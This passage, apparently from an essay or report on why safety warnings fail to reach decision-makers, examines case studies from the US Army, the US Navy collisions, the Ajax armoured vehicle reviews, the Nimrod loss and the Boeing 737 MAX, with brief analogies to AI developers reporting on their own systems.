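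Leaders also had no agreed standard to compare the reports with. For the first four years in Iraq, there was no clear policy on how much risk to British forces was acceptable or who was responsible for managing it. In June 2006 Houghton reported that troops could "manage Snatch – just" but had no real confidence in the vehicle. Without an agreed limit on risk, a reader could take this as a reason to replace it or as confirmation that the troops were coping.

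The Inquiry relied on official documents and on witnesses who spoke years after the events, so it was unlikely to find concerns that nobody had reported. Its evidence that leaders ignored reports is therefore stronger than any estimate of how many concerns never reached them.

### When the requirements take more time than there is

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, reported in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) that routine army paperwork often gave leaders false information. They based their account on discussions with officers and concluded that untruthfulness was surprisingly common and that the army itself encouraged and sanctioned much of it.

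The process starts when headquarters readily pass requirements down to units, whether or not the units can meet them all. Suppose a commander has 40 days for training, and orders from various headquarters require courses that take 50. The commander can complete at most 80% of them. Reporting 80% would invite questions, especially if every neighbouring unit has reported 100%. The commander therefore certifies that all the training was done and tells the soldiers to skip the courses that seem least useful.

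Headquarters now has perfect reports, so it has no reason to drop a course. If it adds five days of training the following year, the most a commander could honestly report completing falls to 73%. Each false report makes the next truthful one more awkward, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone about a serious danger.

The false statements may look trivial. Wong and Gerras's *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* gives examples such as misstating a trusted sergeant's weight on an evaluation and writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses. Officers who repeatedly make such statements become "ethically numb", a phrase quoted in War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves*, and rationalise away their doubts. They also keep thinking of themselves as honest, which makes the problem harder to admit. *Lying to Ourselves, Part Two* reports that many of the same issues came up when officers described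 combat, even though the stakes are higher there.

This concealment differs from a manager hiding a failing project because headquarters could discover it without an informant. In the example, anyone there could add up the required days, compare them with the calendar and see that the perfect reports cannot all be true. Fixing the problem takes someone with the authority to cancel courses, because otherwise a commander who tells the truth will have the same 50 days of courses and a worse record.

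Discussions with officers are a good way to learn how false reporting works. Officers gain little by admitting that they signed false reports, so their admissions are credible. But the admissions can't show what share of reports was false, and the officers who make them have a reason to blame the volume of requirements rather than themselves. Measuring the problem would require comparing a sample of signed reports with the training that soldiers received.

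An officer who invents a training record may still report a faulty weapon truthfully, because the consequences are so different. Wong and Gerras also acknowledge that the problem they identified may always have existed quietly in the army and in most large bureaucracies. If so, their account explains how false reports become normal but does not show that the army is worse than other organisations or than it used to be.

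### Ships that sailed with lapsed certifications

According to an editorial note, the themes of the republished monograph *Lying to Ourselves, Part One* apply to more than one military service. Two years after the original appeared, the US Navy also had a readiness problem, but its records showed it.

In June and August 2017, the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, both based in Japan, collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. In September, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, testified that 37% of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Navy crews need these certifications in several areas of warfare, including basic ones such as seamanship.

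CNN (2017) reports that the share had been 7% in January 2015, and that more than two-thirds of the expired certifications in the later count had lapsed at least five months earlier. Roughly a quarter of all certifications had therefore been out of date for at least five months, longer than a brief wait for an inspector. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) notes that GAO also counted a growing number of maintenance waivers and took its figures from the Navy's own data.

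The two destroyers were worse off than the average ship. The Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to these findings.

An expired certification shows that nobody has recently confirmed a crew's skill, but the crew may still have it. Many crews with expired certifications had no collisions. The figures are therefore much better evidence that the Navy accepted crews whose readiness it had not recently verified than that expired certifications caused the accidents.

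A Navy waiver called a Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plan let ships operate without the equipment and training that the rules required. Many ships at sea had one, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019).

A waiver can accurately record a gap and give permission to carry on, which is useful if a ship has one minor fault and an urgent task. Routine waivers are dangerous because the ship counts as available despite the gap, and the people planning its next voyage have less reason to ask about it. An AI developer could create the same problem by allowing a launch without an alarm, on the understanding that staff will watch the agent more closely, and then giving the same permission for the next five launches.

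### Did the Navy's leaders know?

At least some of them knew about the cause. In May 2015 GAO found that ships based in Japan had no dedicated training periods in their schedules. The Navy promised to deal with this but had not done so by the time of the collisions, according to WGNO's *Congress grills Navy on ship collisions*. In the meantime, the share of expired certifications rose more than fivefold. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review*, a 2009 Navy report had already found that the search for efficiency was reducing readiness.

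The Navy's own explanation is less clear. Admiral Phil Davidson led the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which covered the two collisions and other accidents. When the Navy published it, Admiral John Richardson, the service's most senior officer, said that demand for ready and certified ships had exceeded supply. He added that leaders had not understood or properly reduced the growing risks, according to Professional Mariner's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*. The review placed much of the blame on commanders in the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, for allowing lax training and failing to recognise the problem.

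But Richardson also said, according to ExecutiveGov, that pressure to meet operational demands had led commanders to "rationalize declining standards", which they could only have done if they had noticed the decline. He was also describing an organisation he led, and misunderstanding a risk is less damaging for a leader than knowingly accepting it.

Both statements may still be true. A commander who approves one waiver knows about one ship's gap but may never see how many other ships have gaps. The 37% figure became public in September 2017, after both collisions, and it is not clear that any senior officer had seen such a total before then. It is likely that the Navy's leaders had the facts they needed to see the danger, but that no one was required to add them up and decide how many gaps were too many.

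More candid crews would have made little difference. The Navy had doubled the number of ships it based overseas since 2006, and a GAO summary describes a fleet strained by high demand. If a captain had refused to sail without valid certifications, someone more senior would have had to cancel the mission or send another crew with the same problem.

### Concealment or impossible demands?

If subordinates were mainly hiding the truth, official records should look better than actual conditions, and leaders should act once they learn of the problem. If leaders were demanding too much, the problem should persist even after they learn of it.

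The Navy fits the second description. Its data showed the expired certifications, and an outside auditor had described the cause two years earlier, but the ships kept sailing. In the US Army, by contrast, the records looked better than reality. If Wong and Gerras are right, people filed false reports because they didn't have time to meet all the requirements, and those reports then hid the fact that the requirements were impossible to meet.

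The case of British equipment in Iraq is harder to classify. Visitors found conditions worse than the reports suggested, and the search for a patrol vehicle moved quickly once Browne took it up. This supports the view that problems need to reach someone with enough authority. But Members of Parliament were asking about the protection of troops in June 2006, the month Browne announced his review, so public pressure may have mattered as much as any new information. The Chiefs of Staff had discussed the surveillance gap, yet it lasted for years, so that delay was not due to a hidden report.

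The explanation affects the choice of remedy. Letting troops report directly to ministers might have shortened the search for a patrol vehicle, because the problem had passed for years between people who could not settle it. Direct reporting would have helped the Navy less unless the person receiving the reports was willing to keep ships in port. When a frontline team says it cannot meet a requirement, leaders have to change the requirement, provide more resources or openly accept the risk.

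### Did the reforms hold?

The Navy says it cancelled all its Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plans in October 2017 and completely restructured how it certifies ships for sea. Any operation outside the surface force commander's guidance now requires notice to a four-star fleet commander, which makes it much harder for senior leaders to claim they didn't know.

However, a notice is weaker than a request for approval, and the officers who receive it are also under pressure to provide ships. If demand still exceeds supply, either fewer ships will sail or the notices will become as routine as the waivers were. Determining which happened would require an independent count of notices and expired certifications over several years, not just the Navy's account of its own reforms. There is good reason to want that count, because the Navy had not kept its 2015 promise by 2017.

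Britain's defence ministry told the Iraq Inquiry that its 2015 policy on protecting troops defined more clearly who owned each risk. The Inquiry said only that the ministry may have dealt with the confusion over who should identify gaps in equipment. After the Inquiry reported, a senior official set up a team to examine how the organisation worked. In the Civil Service blog's *Learning from Chilcot* (2016), the official asked whether staff felt able to challenge received wisdom and whether leaders checked their strategies rigorously enough. The official wrote that the answer to such questions was often "not really" or "not always". Within a few years the ministry faced a similar problem with the Ajax, when warnings about the danger to its crews did not reach ministers.

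## Why did warnings about the Ajax armoured vehicle fail to reach ministers?

Ajax is a family of six types of tracked armoured vehicle that the British Army ordered to replace an older fleet. The National Audit Office reports a £5.522 billion contract for 589 vehicles. In December 2019, soldiers preparing to test Ajax raised concerns about vibration, but the minister responsible for buying it did not hear of the problem until November 2020. The government accepted reforms in 2023. In November 2025, a different minister asked senior officers and officials whether Ajax was safe, and declared it ready for operations after they said it was. Seventeen days later, soldiers on an exercise reported that it had made them ill.

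Two reviews examined the first failure. David King, the Ministry of Defence's director of health and safety, wrote the *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) at the request of the ministry's most senior civil servant. According to Clive Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023), King found failings in how staff had handled safety concerns from the trials and in the ministry's wider system for buying equipment. Sheldon, a senior barrister, concentrated on how the ministry shared information about problems and passed it up the hierarchy. He interviewed many of the people involved and read thousands of pages of documents, mostly about the period from late 2018 to mid-2021. He did not try to establish what caused the technical faults or whether the ministry or the manufacturer was to blame.

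### Who was responsible for Ajax?

The Army was the customer. Its trials unit drove the early vehicles, and a technical safety team in the same directorate looked for hazards. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's procurement agency, managed the equipment project, with technical advice from the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). General Dynamics Land Systems UK built the vehicles.

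One person, the senior responsible owner (SRO), was accountable for the whole programme. According to Sheldon, the SRO had several other jobs, had very little influence over the equipment project and could not add staff to the programme. DE&S sometimes settled important matters within its own chain without the SRO's input.

The ministry had a separate chain for safety, called "duty holding", in which named people were responsible for the risks of an activity and passed a risk upwards when they were no longer willing to accept it. A soldier's complaint could therefore go through line managers, duty holders or DE&S, and people on each route could believe another was the proper one.

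### Eleven months from the crews to the minister

In December 2019 General Dynamics and DE&S signed a safety case for Ajax, but unusually they qualified their approval because some of the evidence was missing. The document said that nobody had fully shown the vehicle to be "Safe by Design", but that it would be "Safe to Operate" if crews kept to certain limits on its use.

Crews rehearsing for the trials raised their concerns about vibration that same month. Sheldon traced what happened next:

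| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | The trials unit's commander accepts advice from DE&S that procedures and a noise and vibration calculator will keep crews safe |
| March 2020 | Trials begin and stop almost at once because of the first COVID-19 lockdown. Shortly before it, the Army's safety team takes several concerns, including noise and vibration, to the Land Systems Safety Regulator |
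| 6 May 2020 | The regulator's team issues a report on the concerns. The next day the report is withdrawn |
| 13 May 2020 | The safety team sends the Land Equipment Safety Officer a brief that lists noise and vibration among its concerns |
| June 2020 | Trials resume |
| July 2020 | DE&S and the Army sign the part of the safety case that they need before the wider Army can train with Ajax |
| September 2020 | The Institute of Naval Medicine reports on tests that it carried out in August |
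| 9 November 2020 | The SRO bans staff from driving the vehicles |
| 13 November 2020 | The Minister for Defence Procurement learns of the problem |
| March to April 2021 | Trials restart and crews report more injuries |
| June 2021 | The trials unit's commander writes that he is no longer content to hold the risk of trials with long periods of driving |
| 25 June 2021 | The SRO halts the trials again after further vibration tests |

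The commander's message in June 2021 was the first formal report of the risk through the duty-holding chain. By then, 18 months had passed since the first complaints, and the minister had known for seven months. The chain the ministry had designed for safety risks was slower than the other routes.

The safety team had already gone outside its own chain of command by approaching the regulator. This led to a written report, but the regulator's team never reissued it after it was withdrawn. Staff still discussed the concerns at several meetings in May and June 2020, but a meeting leaves more room than a formal report for people to disagree later about what they heard and who was supposed to act.

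From the late spring or summer of 2020, the SRO and two other senior officials knew in general terms about the noise and vibration. But until the autumn they did not understand that it threatened the programme more than other hazards did, or that it might already have hurt people. Nobody wrote to the Army's capability director about harm to the crews, although the trials unit was part of his directorate. A director is likely to stop trials if told that soldiers say they have been injured, but not if told only that there is a vibration concern.

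### How a 10% chance became "achievable"

Reporting on the schedule failed in a similar way, and this failure is easier to check because staff put numbers on their doubts. The Army was due to reach initial operating capability (IOC), the stage at which it could send a first Ajax squadron on operations, in July 2020. Staff treated the date as "immovable". After the contract was renegotiated in 2018, Defence Equipment and Support forecast September 2021 instead, but the programme kept the July 2020 date and reduced the number and capability of vehicles required for IOC. The senior responsible owner's note to the ministry's investment committee that December did not explicitly state the new definition or the new forecast.

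In July 2019 the programme director told the SRO that, even with extra resources, there was a 30% chance of meeting the easier target on time. By September the estimate had fallen to 10%. According to Sheldon, reports to headquarters in the same period described delivery as "challenging" but "achievable".

Neither word is false, but "achievable" can describe a target with a 10% chance of success or one with a 90% chance, so it was of little use to headquarters. If headquarters had received the figure itself, even a reader who knew nothing about armoured vehicles could have seen that the programme would probably miss its date, and could have asked why the figure had fallen from 30% to 10% in two months.

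In early 2020, headquarters learned how bad the schedule was. A manager at Defence Equipment and Support reported in January that eight of the eleven critical milestones due in 2019 were incomplete, and at the end of February the ministry's head of finance concluded that the programme could not meet either definition of initial operating capability on time. The programme then set a new date of June 2021.

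The programme's coloured ratings remained hard to interpret. Until April 2021 the programme rated its overall chance of success amber/red, but rated its June 2021 milestone green and its 2025 milestone for the full fleet amber/green. A minister who looked only at the milestone ratings would have seen little to worry about. Staff also assured ministers that the Army's plans to use Ajax in 2023 and 2025 were "on track". In April 2021 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which reviews major government projects, lowered its own rating to red. By July nobody could confidently forecast when either milestone would be met.

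Sheldon considered the programme director's view more realistic than the SRO's, yet reports to headquarters and ministers left it out. Including it would not have required deciding who was right. If a report gives the SRO's forecast and adds that the programme director puts the chance at 10%, the reader knows that two informed people disagree and can ask both why.

### Why did people hold back?

Sheldon attributed the failures to errors of judgement, optimism bias and how the organisations worked together. He found no evidence of misconduct. He also did not find that anyone had misled ministers or Parliament, according to a government statement that Forces News reported. He described people who mostly thought they were following the rules or being helpful.

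Some people interpreted their responsibilities too narrowly. Line managers in the Army's capability directorate said it was not their job to escalate safety concerns that belonged in the duty-holding chain. DE&S discouraged Dstl from taking technical concerns directly to the Army's safety team, though the two groups shared some of those concerns. During the trials, senior people in different organisations each assumed that someone else would spot a serious problem. British troops in Iraq had waited years for a better patrol vehicle partly because the ministry had made no one person responsible for requesting it. Several people were responsible for safety on Ajax, but the divisions between their jobs had much the same effect.

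Other staff were reluctant to escalate the vibration problem until they understood it and had evidence. Gathering evidence takes time, money and access to specialists. Senior leaders can provide these more easily than a trials crew can, but only if they hear about a problem before it is proven. The Institute of Naval Medicine carried out its tests eight months after the first complaints.

Another cause was a "leave it with me" attitude. Some staff wanted to solve problems themselves and spare their overworked leaders, and many saw escalation as a sign of failure. Sheldon accepted that problems are usually better solved at a lower level, particularly on military operations, where waiting for instructions can be dangerous. But he thought that people buying equipment should seek advice and share information more readily. Equipment programmes can last for decades, so there is usually time to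 tell a director about a possible fault, even if it takes a day.

The fixed date made all of this worse. It led to compromises on safety and influenced several decisions to continue the trials despite safety concerns. It also drew effort from later milestones to the next one, so the programme met some short-term targets by increasing its later risks. A tester who finds a fault a week before an AI model's launch faces similar pressure, because everyone can see the drawbacks of a delay while the harm from the fault remains uncertain.

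Staff passed some warnings upward, but these were easy to miss. Junior staff sometimes described problems ineffectively, and nobody followed up. Formal reports with a clear recommendation worked better. Senior leaders did not always tell staff what they had decided, so people who had raised a concern thought nobody was listening. When meetings moved online during the pandemic, people also lost the informal conversations in corridors and offices where they had often learned of problems.

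### What did Sheldon recommend?

Sheldon made 24 recommendations and warned that none was "a magic bullet". Recommendations 16 to 23 concern information flow and escalation. Three ideas in Recommendations 16 to 20 most directly address what happened in 2019 and 2020.

One remedy is a contact outside the chain of command who can advise people whose concerns are blocked and "join the dots" between reports from different teams. The safety team approached the regulator, which showed that staff would go outside the chain if they had to, but Sheldon thought this depended too much on individual courage. A designated contact would have helped most with the divisions between organisations, since someone who heard from Dstl, the safety team and the trials crews could have seen that their concerns overlapped. But such a contact can only connect concerns that people report, and has to persuade someone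 else to stop a trial.

Another reform is to include dissent in briefings. This would have brought the programme director's estimate to headquarters without requiring him to bypass the SRO, who could still have argued that it was too pessimistic. The reform is easy to adopt, but whoever writes the briefing also decides which disagreements to include, so a writer determined to sound optimistic could comply by mentioning only minor ones.

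Sheldon also recommended that staff escalate "seeds of doubt", a form of reporting for awareness. In December 2019 the trials unit's commander could have told his director that crews were worried about vibration, that DE&S had said the limits on use would protect them, and that he would report again after the first week of trials. The director could then have taken no action, or asked someone to measure the vibration before the trials began. A low threshold for reporting produces more false alarms, but a single message about a possible injury would not have overwhelmed anyone.

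This advice is in some tension with the finding that formal reports with a clear recommendation had the most effect, because a person with only a suspicion has nothing to recommend yet. Staff could reconcile the two by putting early warnings in writing and saying plainly that they are unproven. This would also leave a record for their successors. The Ajax programme needed such records because key people left in quick succession and took their knowledge with them.

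James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, presented the government's response in June 2023. It accepted 15 of the recommendations and the other nine "in principle", Forces News reported. Cartlidge said the ministry had in many cases already recognised and acted on the behaviour Sheldon criticised. In the *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, he also recalled the defence secretary's view that the programme had "turned a corner".

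### A minister asks whether Ajax is safe

The Army declared IOC on 15 September 2025, nearly two months after Ajax had met all the criteria, according to a written answer to Parliament, *General Dynamics* (Pollard, 2026). Luke Pollard, the Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, then had to decide whether to confirm it, and he first asked senior staff for assurances about safety. He received them in writing from the head of the Army and the acting national armaments director, who oversees defence procurement, according to UK Defence Journal's *Defence minister received assurances from chiefs Ajax was safe*. The ministry declared IOC on 5 November, according to *Ajax Vehicles* (Pollard, 2025), although some reports give 6 November.

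On 22 November the Army halted Titan Storm, an exercise on Salisbury Plain, after soldiers reported symptoms of the kind that noise and vibration cause. According to Ward, in *Army blames soldiers’ ‘user error’ after Ajax crews left vomiting and shaking*, 35 soldiers across 23 vehicles had symptoms, and some were vomiting and shaking. Pollard paused training with Ajax, and in December he stopped all trials after another soldier reported symptoms. By late January, 25 of the 35 had returned to duty, doctors were still monitoring eight, and two turned out to have symptoms unrelated to Ajax. All 35 were back on normal duties by the end of April.

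Pollard also ordered a review of the advice that ministers had received, and announced its results on 22 January 2026. As Markson explains in *‘Angry is an understatement’* (2026), the review found that officials' description of Ajax as safe to operate was accurate, but that their account of the known risks was incomplete. The advice did not reflect "the full breadth of known aggregated safety risk", particularly vibration-related injuries and the programme's earlier problems. Ministers should also have heard more about what it took to operate the vehicle safely.

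The distinction dates from the 2019 safety case, in which "safe to operate" meant that crews would be safe if they kept to the limits. A minister who hears only that phrase cannot tell how strict the limits are, how often crews exceed them or how many people have already been hurt.

Pollard went further than the review, saying that inaccurate information had directly contributed to the decision to declare IOC, and that people had raised problems but these "were not being elevated to an appropriate level". He withdrew the declaration. The SRO left the post, though Pollard would not discuss individual cases.

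A second review, by Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, followed in November 2026 and examined the events before the IOC declaration. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, reports that the day before the declaration, Pollard asked five people about the safety risk: the SRO, the commander of the Field Army, the head of the Army and his deputy, and the national armaments director. They wrongly assured him that the problems were in the past. Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He attributed the failure to optimism bias, poor communication and poor listening.

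The strength of five reassurances as evidence depends on where the five people got their information. Suppose each of them has a 30% chance of knowing about recent injuries and mentioning them. If they learn about Ajax independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will mention the injuries (1 − 0.7⁵). If they all rely on the same summary, the chance stays at 30% however many of them the minister asks. At least three of the five belonged to the same Army hierarchy, so their sources probably overlapped.

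The wording of a question also affects the answer. People can answer "Is it safe?" with a yes, but they would have to give figures if asked how many crew members had reported symptoms that year, or names if asked who disagreed with the declaration. According to Westminster Brief's *Ajax*, the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty later asked Pollard how many soldiers had suffered noise and vibration injuries on three exercises between July and Titan Storm, and complained that an earlier written question had gone unanswered.

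There may have been open disagreement as well. A Greek news report, Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax*, states that the ministry declared IOC without the agreement of the commander of land forces, who had warned that Ajax was not ready. This second-hand account seems to conflict with the report that the Field Army's commander reassured Pollard. Both could be true if the commander thought Ajax was safe but not ready, since Pollard had asked about safety. The same article quotes Obese-Jecty's claim that Pollard declined to meet the SRO in person before the declaration. If so, the minister gave up a chance to ask follow-up questions, but Obese-Jecty speaks for the opposition and had a political reason to emphasise the refusal.

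### What made the soldiers ill?

An Army safety investigation found no single cause for the symptoms and measured noise and vibration below the legal limits, Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April. Investigators pointed to a combination of technical faults, such as incorrect track tension and loose or missing bolts, along with the cold, poor air quality inside the vehicle, and differences in training and experience. A panel of 51 experts later agreed that Ajax was safe when soldiers operated and maintained it within the correct limits, and made 41 recommendations, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026).

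Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly told MPs in March that soldiers had not operated and maintained the vehicles to specification. She explained that track tension changes during a long cross-country drive, and did not accuse the soldiers of ignoring the rules. Under new guidance, crews might have to check the tracks every time they stopped. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was unconvinced, and its chairman called the explanation "an insult to intelligence", according to Dartford in *MPs question if Army’s £6.3 billion Ajax armoured vehicle will ever be ...*. The committee noted that the ministry had not explained how soldiers could do these checks during long periods of combat.

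The argument is about what counts as a fault in the vehicle and what counts as misuse. A vehicle that is safe only when crews follow a procedure they cannot follow in battle is not safe for battle. Simcock concluded that the vehicles' quality at the time of the IOC declaration was "well short" of what real operations would have required. He also found many faults in their design and construction that made them unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. This does not contradict the Army's investigation, which examined what had caused the symptoms on one exercise. But a minister deciding whether to declare Ajax ready for operations needed to know whether it was fit for them.

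These findings also limit how much harm can be attributed to the incomplete advice. A fuller history of vibration injuries might have persuaded Pollard to delay the declaration, but it would not necessarily have revealed loose bolts or bad air, and the Army might have held the exercise anyway as part of its training.

### Did the reforms fail?

By November 2025 the reforms had not ensured that a minister would hear the full risk, even when he asked about it directly. Simcock found many of the same shortcomings as Sheldon "despite a complete leadership crew change", and took this as a clear sign that the causes were cultural and systemic. That inference is reasonable, because if a few over-optimistic individuals had caused the first failure, replacing them should have prevented the second. His other criticisms also resemble those in the earlier review. Leaders often disregarded staff's concerns,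 and he called the programme's safety culture "outdated and immature", as LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* reports. Some soldiers felt that the Army had used them as "crash test dummies", according to Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*.

It is harder to say why the reforms failed. The ministry may have carried them out only on paper, or they may have been too weak even when carried out properly. Accepting a recommendation "in principle" sets no deadline, and Sheldon had already found that the programme followed up earlier reviews selectively. When Pollard set up his ministerial review, he asked it to assess how well the department had implemented the actions from previous reviews, so he evidently considered the question open. Poor implementation would call for deadlines and checks,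 but reforms that were too weak would need to be replaced.

The recurrence also can't show how often the reforms worked. If an engineer used an outside contact in 2024 to report a faulty brake and someone fixed it, no inquiry would have followed. Ajax attracted several reviews of its reporting because its problems became public. To judge the reforms fairly, the ministry would need to compare how many early warnings reached senior leaders, and how quickly, across several programmes before and after 2023.

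A few of the newer measures change who has authority as well as encouraging people to speak up. In April 2026, Pollard announced that different named people in the Army's chain of command would be responsible for operating Ajax and for maintaining it, so that the desire to use a vehicle could not override the need to repair it. This should help if the person in charge of maintenance can keep a vehicle off an exercise. Other measures still depend on trust. Forces News' *Pick up the phone* reports that a wider review of whistleblowing in defence made 13 recommendations in September 2026 after finding that staff had "inconsistent" confidence in it.

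The removal of the SRO could improve or worsen the advice ministers receive. Officials who see a colleague lose a post after incomplete advice may write fuller briefings. They may also attach every known risk to every submission, which would protect them but leave the minister to find the serious ones. General Dynamics now reports to Pollard every 30 days on its work to improve quality. This gives him more direct information from the factory, but General Dynamics builds the vehicles, so he still needs someone else to check its reports.

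## What goes wrong when a developer reports on the safety of its own system?

General Dynamics knows more about the Ajax than the minister who reads its reports, but bad news could lose the company money and future orders. Every owner that reports on its own system faces the same problem.

When a developer reports on the safety of its own system, the problem is usually called a conflict of interest. The term covers several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 help show how these failures differ.

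### How did the Nimrod's safety case miss the fire risk?

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air pipe low in the fuselage. The aircraft's manufacturers had created this danger in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

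The crew could not have prevented the accident. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, they operated the aircraft correctly, engineers had maintained it correctly, and the parts involved worked as designed. Someone had to examine the design to find the flaw. Regulations introduced in September 2002 gave the Ministry of Defence a reason to do so by requiring a safety case for every type of military aircraft.

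BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the ministry carried out the third, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of his review, Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

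BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the danger from the hot air pipe. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems wrote only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

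Both the ministry and its adviser QinetiQ had BAE Systems' reports and should have caught the concealment. The ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the most important meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Either organisation could have exposed the problem by asking how many hazards were still open.

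The three approvals provided little more assurance than one, as with the five reassurances about Ajax, because the ministry's team and QinetiQ had largely relied on BAE Systems. The ministry's team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

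A more honest handover might still not have saved XV230, because the ministry's team later assessed the outstanding hazards and wrongly rated the pipe "tolerable".

### What did the manufacturer not know?

The Nimrod's safety case also contained false statements that BAE Systems had no obvious reason to invent. The Military Aviation Authority lists several:

| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
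|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the pipe | The area had neither |
| The hot air pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

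The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod could have corrected most of these errors. But no one at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

A developer doesn't always know the most about its own system. BAE Systems knew how its predecessors had designed the Nimrod, while the RAF knew how it had aged and how crews used it. An AI developer may likewise know how it trained an agent but not what permissions its customers have given it.

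Everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989. The complete combination of hazards had existed for only about 17 years when XV230 caught fire, and the RAF had begun to use its Nimrods more heavily only in the late 1990s. Past success also can't rule out a rare disaster. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports Haddon-Cave's observation that a record of past incidents could have made the space shuttle Challenger look safe on the day before it was lost.

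In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". At the time, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while going through repeated reorganisations. Haddon-Cave concluded that this had distracted it from keeping aircraft safe to fly.

### How did Boeing employees act for the regulator?

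A military aircraft has a single safety case, whereas in commercial aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make their own safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority considers separate arguments workable because airliners operate in a stable and well-understood setting. However, the manufacturer's argument may depend on what an airline's pilots do. For the 737 MAX, it depended on pilots reacting correctly to software they had never heard of.

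The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and that Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing all 157.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to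 raise it.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so US law allows it to delegate some of the work. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's own employees act as the FAA's authorised representatives. A representative checks whether a design meets a particular rule and, if it does, approves it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA keeps the decisions it considers most important and supervises the rest. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

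The representatives therefore performed both roles as employees of the same company. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

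### Who knew about MCAS?

Information about MCAS was lost at several points between Boeing's engineers and the pilots:

| Date | What Boeing staff learned or decided | Who did not hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and considers the result catastrophic | The FAA, although some of its authorised representatives at Boeing know |
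| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training | Outsiders, who have less reason to examine MCAS separately |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asks colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous | The final design still relies on one sensor |
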